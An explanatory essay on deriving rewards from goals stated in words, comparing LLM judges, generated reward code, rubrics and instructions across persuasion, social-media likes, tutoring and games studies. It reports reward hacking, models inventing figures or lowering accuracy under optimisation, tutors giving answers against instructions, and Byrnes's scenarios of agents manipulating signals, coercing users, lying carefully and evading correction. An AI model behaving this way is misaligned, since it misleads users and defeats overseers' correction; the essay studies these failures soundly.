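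In another test, the user gave GPT-3 only the name of an objective, such as equality or Pareto-optimality (no player can gain without another losing). GPT-3 had to pick the outcomes of simple two-player games that met it. Its accuracy was 61 percent, compared with 19 percent when the prompt left the objective out. It could usually define the objective correctly but made mistakes applying the definition to the payoffs. Similarly, a judge of lessons can describe well what engages children and then misjudge a particular draft.

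GPT-3 is obsolete, and a current model would handle these games easily, but the yes-or-no format remains a problem. If a judge calls every draft engaging, every draft gets the same reward, and training can't favor the better ones. Newer systems therefore tend to use comparisons, as Duel-Evolve does, or graded scores on several criteria.

### Rewards written as code

Asking a large model for every score can also be too slow and expensive. Su and colleagues estimate that a single GPT-4 call takes 1 to 10 seconds and costs 1 to 10 cents. A simulated robot may train for 5 million steps, so even at the low end, a call at every step would take 58 days and cost $50,000. If the model instead writes the reward once, as a program, each score takes microseconds to compute.

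Two systems published in 2024, Text2Reward and Eureka, established this approach. Both give a language model a description of the task and information about the simulator, and the model writes a reward function in Python. Text2Reward improves one function at a time, while Eureka writes several, trains an agent on each and asks the model to improve the best one. Su and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 percent, and that Text2Reward achieved success rates above 94 percent on new locomotion tasks.

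Eureka needs a separate measure of success to decide which reward is best, and a person has to write that measure. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025), in *REvolve*, point out that anyone who could write a good measure of driving could probably have written a good reward for it. Their system uses people's judgments instead. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and a simulated car trains on each. Ten people then watch pairs of short clips, choose the better driving and tick boxes for what was good or needs work. GPT-4 uses this feedback to change one term of a successful reward or combine terms from two successful ones. The cycle runs seven times.

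A fresh group of people then compared the best car from each method, and their choices gave each one an Elo rating, which is essentially a Bradley-Terry score on a different scale. A human driver scored 1586, REvolve 1575, Eureka (with the same kind of human feedback) 1499 and a reward written by experts 1397. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer REvolve's driving to that of the expert reward about 74 percent of the time. Besides the description, REvolve's reward drew on about 1,400 human comparisons, at 20 pairs per person in each round. When a hand-written measure replaced those comparisons, REvolve's rating was 1529.

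People can read a reward written as code and find its mistakes. In one function that Hazra and colleagues print, the car loses 1 point for crashing but can regain it in the same step by driving at the ideal speed. Another function deducts 100 points for a crash. GPT-4 combined the two and kept the larger penalty.

An explicit reward is limited by the variables it can use. A simulator provides speed, distance and collisions. For a lesson, a program can count questions, exercises and long sentences, but it has no variable for whether a ten-year-old cares about the answer.

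Available metrics can also be misleading. When Hazra and colleagues trained cars in heavier traffic with REvolve's best driving reward, the cars lasted an average of 135 of 1,000 steps, while a human driver completed all 1,000. Yet the hand-written measure of success gave the cars 0.68 and the human 0.75. The researchers suspect that the car's vision system sometimes missed oncoming traffic, a problem that rewriting the reward would not fix.

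### Comparing a sentence with a picture

Some goals are easy to recognize by sight but hard to express as a formula. *VLM-RM* (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot using sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". It used CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into vectors (lists of numbers), with matching images and sentences pointing in similar directions. The reward at each moment was the cosine similarity between the vectors for the sentence and an image of the robot. An optional step compared the goal with a plainer sentence, "a humanoid", to make the reward depend less on what all the images have in common.

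The robot learned to kneel, sit in the lotus position and do the splits, but struggled to stand on one leg or cross its arms. It learned to kneel only when the reward came from the largest CLIP model available. The reward captured the general shape of a pose better than its details.

*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) scores an image as 0.7 times its similarity to the goal sentence minus 0.3 times its similarity to the starting image. In a test on six recorded robot episodes, with four images from each, the score always rose between the first image and the last. But it rose on only 13 of the 18 steps from one image to the next, and it was less reliable for small movements, such as putting a peg in a hole.

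The formula also rewards any change from the starting image. Suppose that opening a drawer raises the similarity to the goal from 0.25 to 0.28 and lowers the similarity to the starting image from 1 to 0.9. The score rises by 0.051, of which 0.03 comes from the drop in similarity to the starting image. Knocking the cabinet over would also raise the score in this way. Zhang and colleagues use the score to supplement a hand-made reward. Computing the score takes about 5 milliseconds per image, while having a model describe the image in words takes about 2 seconds.

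This method would have little to compare in the fractions lesson. A photograph might show pupils with their hands up, but not whether they want to answer the question or ask to leave the room.

### Written principles and rubrics

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. A model criticises and compares replies according to written principles, such as being helpful and harmless, and its verdicts become a training signal. The same principles apply to every prompt. Shan and Shao (2026) note in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that optimising too much for these principles led to boilerplate and overly harsh replies.

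Rubrics can be much more specific than this, and developers can have a model write a new one for each prompt. A judge model scores the reply on each criterion, and a program usually adds up the scores:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here $c_k$ is one of the $K$ criteria, $s$ is the judge's score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$ on that criterion, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. The total can serve as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same penalty for drifting from the starting model.

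In some methods from 2026, the criteria change during training. Shan and Shao give an example from a system called EvoLM, which replaced vague criteria such as "Ensure mathematical accuracy" with checkable ones such as "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48". This precision seems to matter more for smaller judge models than for larger ones.

Of the explicit rewards, rubrics have spread furthest into commercial language models. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. GLM-5's criteria include creativity and expressiveness, which are close to engagement. The developers of Step-Audio-R1.5, a speech model, used rubrics more cautiously. They applied them to things like required content and a consistent persona, but left tone and naturalness to ordinary preference comparisons.

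That caution seems reasonable, because a criterion usually specifies what to look for but not how to decide. For broad qualities such as helpfulness, Shan and Shao report a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.3 to 0.4 with people's consensus, even when the rubric describes each level of performance. If there are no ties, that means agreeing with the consensus on the order of 65 to 70 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model can also learn during training to exploit the literal wording of a criterion.

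### Four criteria for the fractions lesson

Suppose a model turns "more engaging" into the four criteria below, and a judge scores two drafts from 0 to 10 on each. One draft is a funny story about sharing a pizza, and the other is an activity in which pupils fold strips of paper into halves, thirds and quarters.

| Criterion | Weight | Pizza story | Paper strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils have something to do | 4 | 4 | 9 |
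| Opens with a puzzle | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Uses everyday examples | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Is funny | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| **Weighted total** | | **62** | **64** |
| **Total if humour has weight 3** | | **71** | **66** |

The paper strips win by two points. If the weight of humour rises from 2 to 3, the pizza story wins by five, even though the drafts and the judge's scores are the same. The ranking reverses when the weight passes about 2.3. The model has to guess whether humour should count for 2 or 3, because "more engaging" doesn't specify a weight. A scoring error by the judge can also change the winner. With the original weights, lowering the paper strips' activity score from 9 to 8 would take four points off that draft's total and put the pizza story ahead.

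The teacher's choice between the drafts would help to settle the weight on humour. If the teacher prefers the paper strips, that weight must be below 2.3, given the other three weights. More comparisons would narrow the range.

### What a fixed score gains and loses

Once the rubric exists, the company can read it, argue about it, and test it on lessons that teachers have already ranked before applying the same criteria to all 10,000 lessons. With only "more engaging" in the prompt, nobody can see how much weight the model gives to humour.

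A rubric is less fixed than code because the judge has to interpret it. Shan and Shao describe *semantic drift*, in which a criterion's wording stays the same but the meaning of its scores changes, for example because the judge has had further training. They propose periodically rescoring a fixed set of replies and measuring drift as 1 minus the correlation between the new and original scores. This gives the company something to monitor, though nobody has yet shown how well it works in practice.

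The table also leaves out much that a colleague would have understood. None of the four criteria requires the mathematics to be right, so a hilarious lesson in which a half plus a third makes two fifths could come first. Adding correctness as a fifth criterion wouldn't fully solve this, because enough jokes could still make up for a wrong answer. The program has to reject incorrect lessons before it adds up the scores. The table ignores context too, although folding paper suits a classroom but not a hall with 300 pupils. A model could write a separate rubric for the hall, but a total of 64 on one rubric wouldn't mean the same as 64 on the other.

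Turning a description into an explicit reward removes the chance to reinterpret the goal, which is the hardest loss to repair. A teacher who sees the pizza story might realise that "engaging" never meant "funny". A person rewriting the lesson would adjust immediately, but an optimiser with fixed weights would keep adding jokes.

*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns a user's comments into an explicit reward, but rebuilds that reward in every round. The system tries a batch of options and asks the user about the results in ordinary language. A language model then uses everything the user has said so far to label which of two results the user would prefer, for many pairs. A statistical model (a Gaussian process) turns these labels into a score for each option and estimates how uncertain that score is, and a standard search method picks the next batch. Because the system creates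 the labels again in every round, later comments can change the ranking of earlier options. If the options were drafts of a text, for example, a late remark such as "jokes are fine, but not instead of exercises" could change how earlier drafts rank. On test problems such as car design and indoor comfort, LILO did better than methods that learn from conventional feedback and better than language models searching on their own, especially when there was little feedback.

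### Goals in words, rewards from measurements

A rater using a rubric scores a lesson before any pupil has seen it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) call this *prejudgement* and argue that it usually limits what an agent can achieve, because the agent can't discover good strategies that the rater doesn't appreciate. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure the consequences of the agent's actions. People can supply these too, for example by eating a cake and saying whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

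In their proposal, users would still state their goals in words. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, then choose measured signals and combine them into a reward that suits the goal. For "improve my fitness", the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For "help me learn Spanish", it might be exam results. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would be adjusted to fit their reports. A little human feedback to the network could then guide a great deal of learning from the measured signals.

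For the fractions lesson, the signals might be evidence from the class itself, such as how many pupils finished the exercises, what they could do a week later and whether they asked for more. But Silver and Sutton only sketch this approach and report no experiment. The approach also assumes that the network can infer a reward from a goal stated in words, which is the ability in question. The network would have to work out from "more engaging" that finished exercises matter more than time spent on the page.

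Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the plan would fail with a sufficiently capable agent, which could raise any of these signals in ways nobody wants. It could attach a wearable step tracker to a paint shaker, bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam, or, if the reward includes user satisfaction, force users to report that they are satisfied. Silver has suggested in a podcast that a system that noticed people's distress would change course, but Byrnes replies that an agent can manipulate signals of distress too.

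Byrnes doesn't think that adjusting the mix of signals would help. Suppose the network can choose weights for 100 signals. If every possible combination leads to dangerous behaviour when an agent maximises it, choosing among them cleverly only changes which danger results. The argument depends on that premise, which is most plausible for the kind of agent Byrnes has in mind, one that can make long-term plans and act freely in the world. Byrnes accepts that developers can currently fix a bad reward by watching what goes wrong, as they could with the boat in CoastRunners, but expects this to stop working once an agent can anticipate the correction and avoid it. A model that only writes lessons can't bribe an examiner, but it could still learn to write lessons that pupils finish because they are too easy.

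In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that when rewards depend only on visible behaviour, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, so the agent may learn to lie more carefully. Similarly, a reward based on a camera in the classroom would be the same for interested pupils and for pupils who have just learned to look at the screen.

Byrnes also objects, in the original criticism and in *Foom & Doom 2*, that reward functions are written in code, not natural language, so a designer can't just write "support human well-being". Rubrics weaken this objection, since a judge model can score behaviour against those words. Byrnes answers that putting a learned component inside the reward changes how an agent exploits it but doesn't prevent the exploitation. The disagreement is therefore about whether a judge still interprets a phrase correctly when a capable agent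 is searching for the judge's mistakes.

### Has reward engineering ended?

These methods still need human judgment, so they only partly support Su and colleagues' claim that hand-made rewards are becoming obsolete, even though they are the main evidence for it. With REvolve, nobody wrote the reward formula for driving, but people watched the clips and chose the better driving. With a rubric, someone has to check the criteria and weights.

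Su and colleagues qualify their claim. They warn that a model can write a reward that looks plausible but is unsafe. Multi-agent demonstrations have typically involved only 2 to 10 agents, and the field has no standard tests of whether behaviour matches a description. They propose five experiments to test the claim but have not run them. They say the change would be premature for systems of many agents if generated rewards kept doing worse than expert-written ones even after revision. For the near future, they expect language models to draft rewards that engineers then refine.

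One experiment proposed by Su and colleagues would ask 60 people to predict an agent's behaviour from either about 20 lines of reward code or a two-sentence description of the goal. They expect the description to produce better predictions, particularly among people without technical training. They may be right if the code matches the description, but otherwise the agent will follow the code, and people who have read only the description won't be able to predict the mistake.

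## Instruction and reward compared on the same goal

The company with 10,000 lessons would want to know how much a reward adds to an instruction before paying for one. Putting "more engaging" in the prompt costs almost nothing, while a reward needs data, a judge and many more drafts. Researchers have tried both instructions and explicit rewards for political persuasion, winning likes, mathematics tutoring, games and robot control. In all but the games, they used the reward in addition to the instruction, so those results show how much a reward adds to an instruction, not how well it works alone.

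### Persuading people about politics

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A method's effect is the difference between the final ratings of people a model tried to persuade and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

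The models received one of eight prompts at random. The simplest was "Be as persuasive as you can", and it moved opinion by 8.34 points. A prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points. The next-best prompt beat the simplest one by only 1.37 points. Prompts to use two campaigning techniques, deep canvassing (drawing out the other person's views before arguing) and moral reframing (tying the issue to that person's values), did worse than the simplest one. Another prompt described all the strategies and let the model choose, but it did less well than the prompt to use facts and evidence. So the models didn't find the most effective approach when told only to be persuasive, or even when given a list that included it.

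The explicit reward was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The persuading model's weights didn't change.

This selection added 2.32 points for open-weight models and 0.63 points for developers' own models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. In the accepted manuscript of the journal version, Hackenburg and colleagues also give the baselines, which make the methods easier to compare.

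| Method | Effect without it | Effect with it | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use information | 8.34 | 10.60 | 27% |
| Reward model, open-weight models | 7.3 | about 9.6 | 32% |
| Reward model, developers' own models | 9.8 | about 10.4 | 6% |

The small gain for developers' models averages two experiments. One found no gain (−0.08 points) and the other found a gain of 0.80 points. The researchers suggest that these models may write similar replies at each turn, which would leave the reward model little to choose from. The reward model helped the small Llama 3.1 8B most, raising its persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

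The outcome data were much less useful as examples to imitate. When the researchers trained the open-weight models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, persuasion rose by only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. One reason may be that imitation also copies the many replies that had nothing to do with a conversation's success.

Accuracy fell under both the instruction and the reward. With the instruction to use information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5 it fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. Selection by the reward model lowered it by 2.22 points in open-weight models. These figures come from different models, so they don't show that rewards are safer than instructions. But they do rule out the idea that only explicit rewards have side effects, since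 this instruction asked for *high-quality* facts and still made the conversations less accurate. (A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the claims. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.)

Both methods made the models state more factual claims. When instructed to use information, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation in open-weight models. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The false claims themselves don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make information up, its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. A model that tries to state 25 facts in nine minutes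 probably makes false claims because it runs out of true ones it can recall.

The researchers also selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, based on the language model, prompt and training used. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Of the claims made in them, 29.7 percent were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 percent for the average condition. The article in *Science*, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, still concludes that the methods that increased persuasion systematically decreased accuracy.

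The instruction's success also depended partly on measurement, because the opinion ratings identified the best of the eight prompts, much as they provided the training data for the reward model. The company could similarly try eight prompts on a few real classes and keep the one that pupils respond to best, which would give it a sentence anyone can read rather than a network that outputs a number.

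### Winning likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a goal closer to making a lesson engaging than persuasion is. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write social media posts about news articles. The instruction asked for a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". The models first followed this instruction without further training.

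The reward came from a simulated audience. Each model wrote two posts about an article, and GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters who each commented on the posts and liked one. The simpler training method taught the model to imitate the post that most characters liked, and the other also taught it to predict their comments. El and Zou used 1,024 articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

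The table shows the results. The *excess win rate* is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won against the untrained model, minus 50.

| Model | Trained on | Excess win rate | Posts with unsupported numbers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Choices | 5.44 | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Qwen | Choices and comments | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama | Choices | 2.82 | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Llama | Choices and comments | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

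At best, the audience preferred the trained Qwen's post to the untrained model's in 57.5 percent of comparisons. Comments helped Qwen but not Llama. El and Zou say the comments may have taught the model something about the task, or only the audience's favourite style.

El and Zou call the unsupported numbers disinformation and report a rise of 188.6 percent for Qwen, from about 17 posts in the test set to about 49. For Llama, the number of posts fell from about 80 to about 57. They asked GPT-4o whether each post contained any figure that wasn't in the material the writer had been given. This check would catch a post in which one of the trained models turned "at least 78" deaths in a bombing into 80, but it would miss a false accusation that contained no numbers. The results are strong evidence that Qwen invented more figures, but they don't show that training on likes generally makes models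 less truthful.

The increase also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the training with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training on choices and comments again raised Qwen's rate of unsupported numbers, from 2.70 to 4.79 percent, but training on choices alone lowered it to 2.38 percent. Qwen's starting rates for the two audiences, 1.66 and 2.70 percent, should be the same because the untrained model had not learned from either. The gap suggests that differences of about one point could be noise. The increase in posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour could also be noise, since training with the first audience added only about three or four such posts in 1,024 for the models trained on comments.

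The prompt still included the original instruction to stay faithful to the facts, but training did not penalise posts that broke it. If an invented figure made a post more popular, the model learned from that post like any other. The model would therefore stay faithful only if training happened to leave that behaviour unchanged, as it apparently did with Llama.

The only check with human participants was on a different task, writing sales descriptions. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of product descriptions that Llama had written before and after training. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), close to the 55.9 percent in the simulation. The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people and 49 pairs of descriptions, so the result is less certain than it looks. It is still encouraging evidence that the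 simulated shoppers had roughly human tastes, but it doesn't show that people would like the social media posts.

The shoppers also only chose between two paragraphs, so they couldn't discover a false description as a buyer might. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", although the product information never mentioned silicone. El and Zou note that real users, who know things the simulated audience doesn't, might penalise such inventions. The same problem would arise if children picked whichever of two fractions lessons looked more fun, since few of them would notice a mistake in the arithmetic.

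### Teaching without giving the answer away

"More pedagogical" is a harder request than "more engaging" because post-training rewards chat models for answering questions, while a good tutor often has to hold the answer back. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) tried to change this tendency to answer with a reward, and compared the result with models that were only prompted to tutor.

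Their tutor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. It held conversations of up to 16 turns about mathematics problems with a simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B. After each conversation, the student attempted the problem several times, and a judge model decided whether the tutor had been helpful and had avoided giving the solution away. The reward for the whole conversation was

$$r = r_{\mathrm{sol}} + \lambda\,(r_{\mathrm{ped}} - 1)$$

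Here $r_{\mathrm{sol}}$ is the share of the student's attempts that were correct, and $r_{\mathrm{ped}}$ is 1 if every verdict on the teaching was favourable and 0 otherwise, so $\lambda$ is the penalty for a conversation with any unfavourable verdict.

If one tutor tells a student the answer, the student might then get 9 out of 10 attempts right, compared with 5 out of 10 for a student whose tutor only gives hints. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.75$ for telling the answer, the first conversation gets a reward of 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15 and the second gets 0.5, so training favours hints. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the first gets 0.65, so training favours telling. The preference changes at $\lambda = 0.4$. The phrase "be a good tutor" doesn't specify a value for $\lambda$, so the researchers trained a separate tutor for each of several values.

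The table compares some of these tutors with others on 500 new problems. The second column shows how much the student's success rate rose, in percentage points. The last column shows a teaching quality score from a reward model not used in training.

| Tutor | Rise in success rate | Gave the solution away | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt only** | | | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
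| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7 | 61.0% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.3 | 46.6% | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% | 1.5 |
| **Google's specialised tutor** | | | |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B trained on the reward** | | | |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |

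The fairest comparison is between the same 7B model before and after training. Training with the reward at $\lambda = 0.75$ more than doubled the rise in the student's success rate and cut the share of conversations that gave away the solution by almost two thirds. The prompt alone had not improved both measures. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the 7B model came close to GPT-4o on student success and gave away fewer solutions.

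With $\lambda = 0$, however, the tutor gave away the solution in nine out of ten conversations, three times as often as before training. The researchers note that tutors with low penalties stated solutions directly, or asked questions that nearly gave them away (such as "2+3=?"), even when the prompt told them not to. So training on a reward can override an instruction that is still in the prompt. The effect was much stronger than the one on Qwen's social media posts, presumably because giving away the answer is an easy way to make the student succeed.

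The penalty for giving away solutions is an imprecise control. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.0 increased the share of solutions the tutor gave away from 10.6 to 18.4 percent. Differences between training runs could explain this, and a developer who wanted a certain balance would have to train several tutors and measure each one.

How the tutor learned from the judges' verdicts also mattered. When the researchers trained the 7B model to imitate conversations that the judges had accepted, it still gave the solution away 36.0 percent of the time. When they used a version of direct preference optimisation, with pairs of better and worse conversations, it did so 35.6 percent of the time. Both rates are slightly worse than with the prompt alone. The successful tutors practised on new conversations throughout training, with the reward applied to their current behaviour, so the benefit came from combining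 the reward with this kind of practice.

That practice also gives the trained tutors an advantage in the test, which uses the same simulated student, because the prompted models had never practised with it. The advantage was smaller on an independent benchmark, MathTutorBench, which uses a learned scorer to compare a model's replies with those of human teachers. For replies meant to guide a student, the untrained model beat the teachers 37 percent of the time, and the tutor trained with $\lambda = 1.25$ beat them 57 percent of the time. But the model that had only imitated accepted conversations reached 64 percent, despite its poor results in full conversations. Training with $\lambda = 1.25$ also slightly reduced the tutor's own accuracy at solving problems, from 87 to 83 percent.

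The main weakness of this evidence is that the student is simulated. Llama doesn't learn anything lasting from the conversation; it solves more problems because the tutor's hints are in its prompt when it answers. A ten-year-old might follow the same hints to the right answer but be unable to solve a similar problem the next day. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say that a proper test would measure whether students retain what they learned and can apply it to other problems, and that they have not validated the approach with real students. So although their results are good evidence that the reward changes a tutor's behaviour, they only weakly support the claim that it improves learning.

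### Games and robot control

In the comparisons so far, the same model received an instruction and then a reward as well. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) instead compared two uses of a language model. In one, GPT-4o received a goal in words and chose every action itself. In the other, a smaller model only judged progress towards the goal, and a separate agent learned to act by trial and error.

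GPT-4o received examples of good play, reasoned step by step, and criticised and revised its own plans. For the reward, a model compared two moments from the agent's attempts and chose the one that showed more progress. Llama 3 did this for tasks described in text, and PaliGemma, a small model that accepts images, did it for a simulated robot arm. A Bradley-Terry model turned these choices into a reward, and the agent trained on that reward without access to the game's own score.

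GPT-4o matched the trained agents only on a set of web tasks, such as ticking the right boxes on a page. It did worse at Wordle, at the dungeon game NetHack and at controlling the robot arm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Gemini model did about as well as GPT-4o when they chose the actions. Agents trained on the judges' rewards even did about as well as agents trained on rewards designed by people, with average scores of 89.9 and 86.3. (For the robot arm, the judge had extra training first.)

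The likely explanation is that recognising progress needs less knowledge than choosing an action. To choose well, GPT-4o had to foresee what each action would do. Language models asked to predict the next observation were right 65 percent of the time on the web tasks, 28 percent in Wordle and never in NetHack. A judge can see the outcome of an action without predicting it, and the agent learns the consequences of its actions by trying them. In a simple game where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door to reach a goal, the judge's reward rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door. The game's own reward came only at the end, and agents took much longer to learn from it.

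Klissarov and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the judge's reward as extra information while it played, but this made no significant difference. The reward did help when an algorithm used it to improve an agent over many attempts.

One experiment made the comparison fairer by also training the language model that chose the actions. After a million samples, the agent that learned from the judge's reward succeeded 72 percent of the time. A language model trained on expert demonstrations succeeded 87 percent of the time but used about 350 times as much computation. A language model trained only by reinforcement learning succeeded 9 percent of the time.

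A judge model still has to interpret its instructions correctly. When Klissarov and colleagues changed what the colours mean in Wordle without explaining the new rules in the judge's prompt, its rewards had little to do with how good a position was. Adding the rules to the prompt fixed this. In one robot task, sweeping an object into a hole, the agent succeeded only 15 percent of the time because the judge, PaliGemma, interpreted the images poorly. The researchers describe this test in the earlier version of their paper and report that training the judge on roughly 100 captioned images improved the agent considerably.

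In the same version, rewording the judge's instructions changed what the agent learned. NetHack rewards exploration, and an earlier system had encouraged it with a hand-made formula that reduced the reward for situations the agent had already seen. The researchers dropped the formula and told the judge to avoid favouring repetitive play, which worked about as well. But this required the judge to keep comparing new attempts as the agent improved. Performance collapsed when all the comparisons came from a collection made before training.

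The size of the gap measured with GPT-4o and its contemporaries is out of date, because current models are far better at acting on instructions over many steps. Robot control may be an exception, because it requires many small movements per second that don't correspond to anything people write down.

### What else differed between instruction and reward

Each of the four studies changes other things besides whether the model receives a goal as words or as a score. The table shows some of these other differences.

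| Goal | Source of the reward | Added optimisation | Judge of the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conversations with people | Choosing among 12 or 20 replies at each turn | People |
| Likes | GPT-4o-mini playing characters | Training on posts about 1,024 articles | GPT-4o-mini playing characters |
| Tutoring | A simulated student and a judge model | Training with eight conversations per problem | The same simulated student and a different judge model |
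| Games and control | Llama 3 or PaliGemma | Training a separate agent by trial and error | Game score or task success |

The most serious difference is the amount of optimisation. In the persuasion study, the model with only an instruction wrote one reply, while the reward model had at least 12 to choose from. Picking one of 12 replies at random would gain nothing on average, so the reward model must have contained some information about what persuades people. The persuading model may have contained it too. Researchers could test this by having that model compare 12 of its own replies and send the one it rated most persuasive. In Duel-Evolve, a small model greatly improved its answers by comparing them, which suggests that this method could recover some of the gain without any data about people.

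The rewards also contained different information. Only the persuasion reward drew on how real people had responded, which a model can't fully work out from a prompt. The other rewards came from language models, so part of what the trained models learned may have been those models' preferences. This concern applies most to El and Zou's posts, because the same simulated audience trained the writer and then judged it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reduced the problem by testing with a judge from another developer, though they kept the same student.

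A stronger instruction might also have narrowed the gap. Changing the prompt from "be as persuasive as you can" to one focused on information added about 2.3 points, almost exactly as much as the reward model added to open-weight models. El and Zou tried only one instruction for likes, so nobody knows whether a better one would have matched their training.

In the games, by contrast, GPT-4o was more capable than the models that supplied the rewards, so the trained agents won despite having a weaker judge. This makes it more credible that trial and error was responsible for their wins.

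The side effects aren't comparable either, because each study measured something different. The persuasion study rated the accuracy of claims from 0 to 100 with the help of web search, and found a fall of 2.22 points. El and Zou only looked for invented numbers, and found a rise of 3.13 points in posts with unsupported numbers. The tutoring study counted solutions given away.

A fair test on the fractions lesson would use the same model and the same drafts for both methods. The model would write 16 lessons from the phrase "more engaging" and choose the best by its own comparisons. A reward model trained on how pupils had responded to earlier lessons would choose from the same 16. New classes would try the chosen lessons, and someone who didn't know which method had chosen each one would check the mathematics. Testing a draft picked at random as well would show how much each method improved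 on chance.

### When an explicit reward adds something

Tutoring is the clearest case where instructions alone failed. The prompted models probably understood the request not to give answers away, since a judge from the same Qwen2.5 family could recognise when a tutor had done so from a written description. They gave answers away anyway because their training had made answering a strong habit. Models have similar trouble when asked for text that is difficult to read but informal. When a model can recognise what a goal requires but doesn't do it, training on a reward can change the habit. But the reward has to include everything that matters, as the results for the tutor with no penalty show.

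A reward can also help when a model can recognise success but can't plan the steps that lead to it, as in NetHack. Writing a lesson doesn't usually pose this problem, because the model can write a whole draft and then review it.

The persuasion results are probably the best guide to "more engaging". Current chat models already tend to write in a lively style, so a reward model choosing among their drafts may detect little difference between them, as apparently happened with GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. If so, a reward based on another language model's opinion of the lessons would add little. A reward based on what pupils did could add more, because it would reflect facts the model doesn't have, such as that this year's classes are tired of pizza. But once the company had discovered such a fact, it could also put it in the prompt.

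## What happens when a goal in words is optimised hard

A goal in words might seem safe from reward hacking because it gives a model no score to increase. The boat in CoastRunners circled in a lagoon because the game awarded points for hitting targets, but a goal like "more engaging" has no points attached.

If a model is asked for a more engaging lesson, writes one and stops, nothing scores the lesson, so nothing pushes the model towards strange lessons that happen to score well. But if a company wants to revise a draft 50 times, pick the best of 1,000 or train on the results, it needs a way to decide which drafts are better, usually a judge model. The judge's output then becomes a proxy for how engaging a lesson is, even if the judge only picks one of two drafts and never gives a number. A lesson that the judge overrates can then be chosen over one that is more engaging.

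### Choosing the best of 16 drafts

Suppose a model writes 16 versions of the fractions lesson and the company keeps the one that a judge scores highest. A version's true quality is how well it would engage the class, and the judge's score is that quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.77 on average. The scores vary more than that distribution does, because each is the sum of two independent parts, so their standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. The winning score therefore averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each supplies half of it:

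$$\underbrace{2.50}_{\text{winner's score}} = \underbrace{1.25}_{\text{true quality}} + \underbrace{1.25}_{\text{error}}$$

The chosen lesson is better than a typical draft, but by only half as much as its score suggests. A perfect judge would have picked a lesson 1.77 better than a typical draft. With 1,000 drafts, the winning lesson would have an average score of 4.58 and an average true quality of 2.29. The score would then overstate the lesson's quality by more, but the extra drafts would still improve the lesson chosen.

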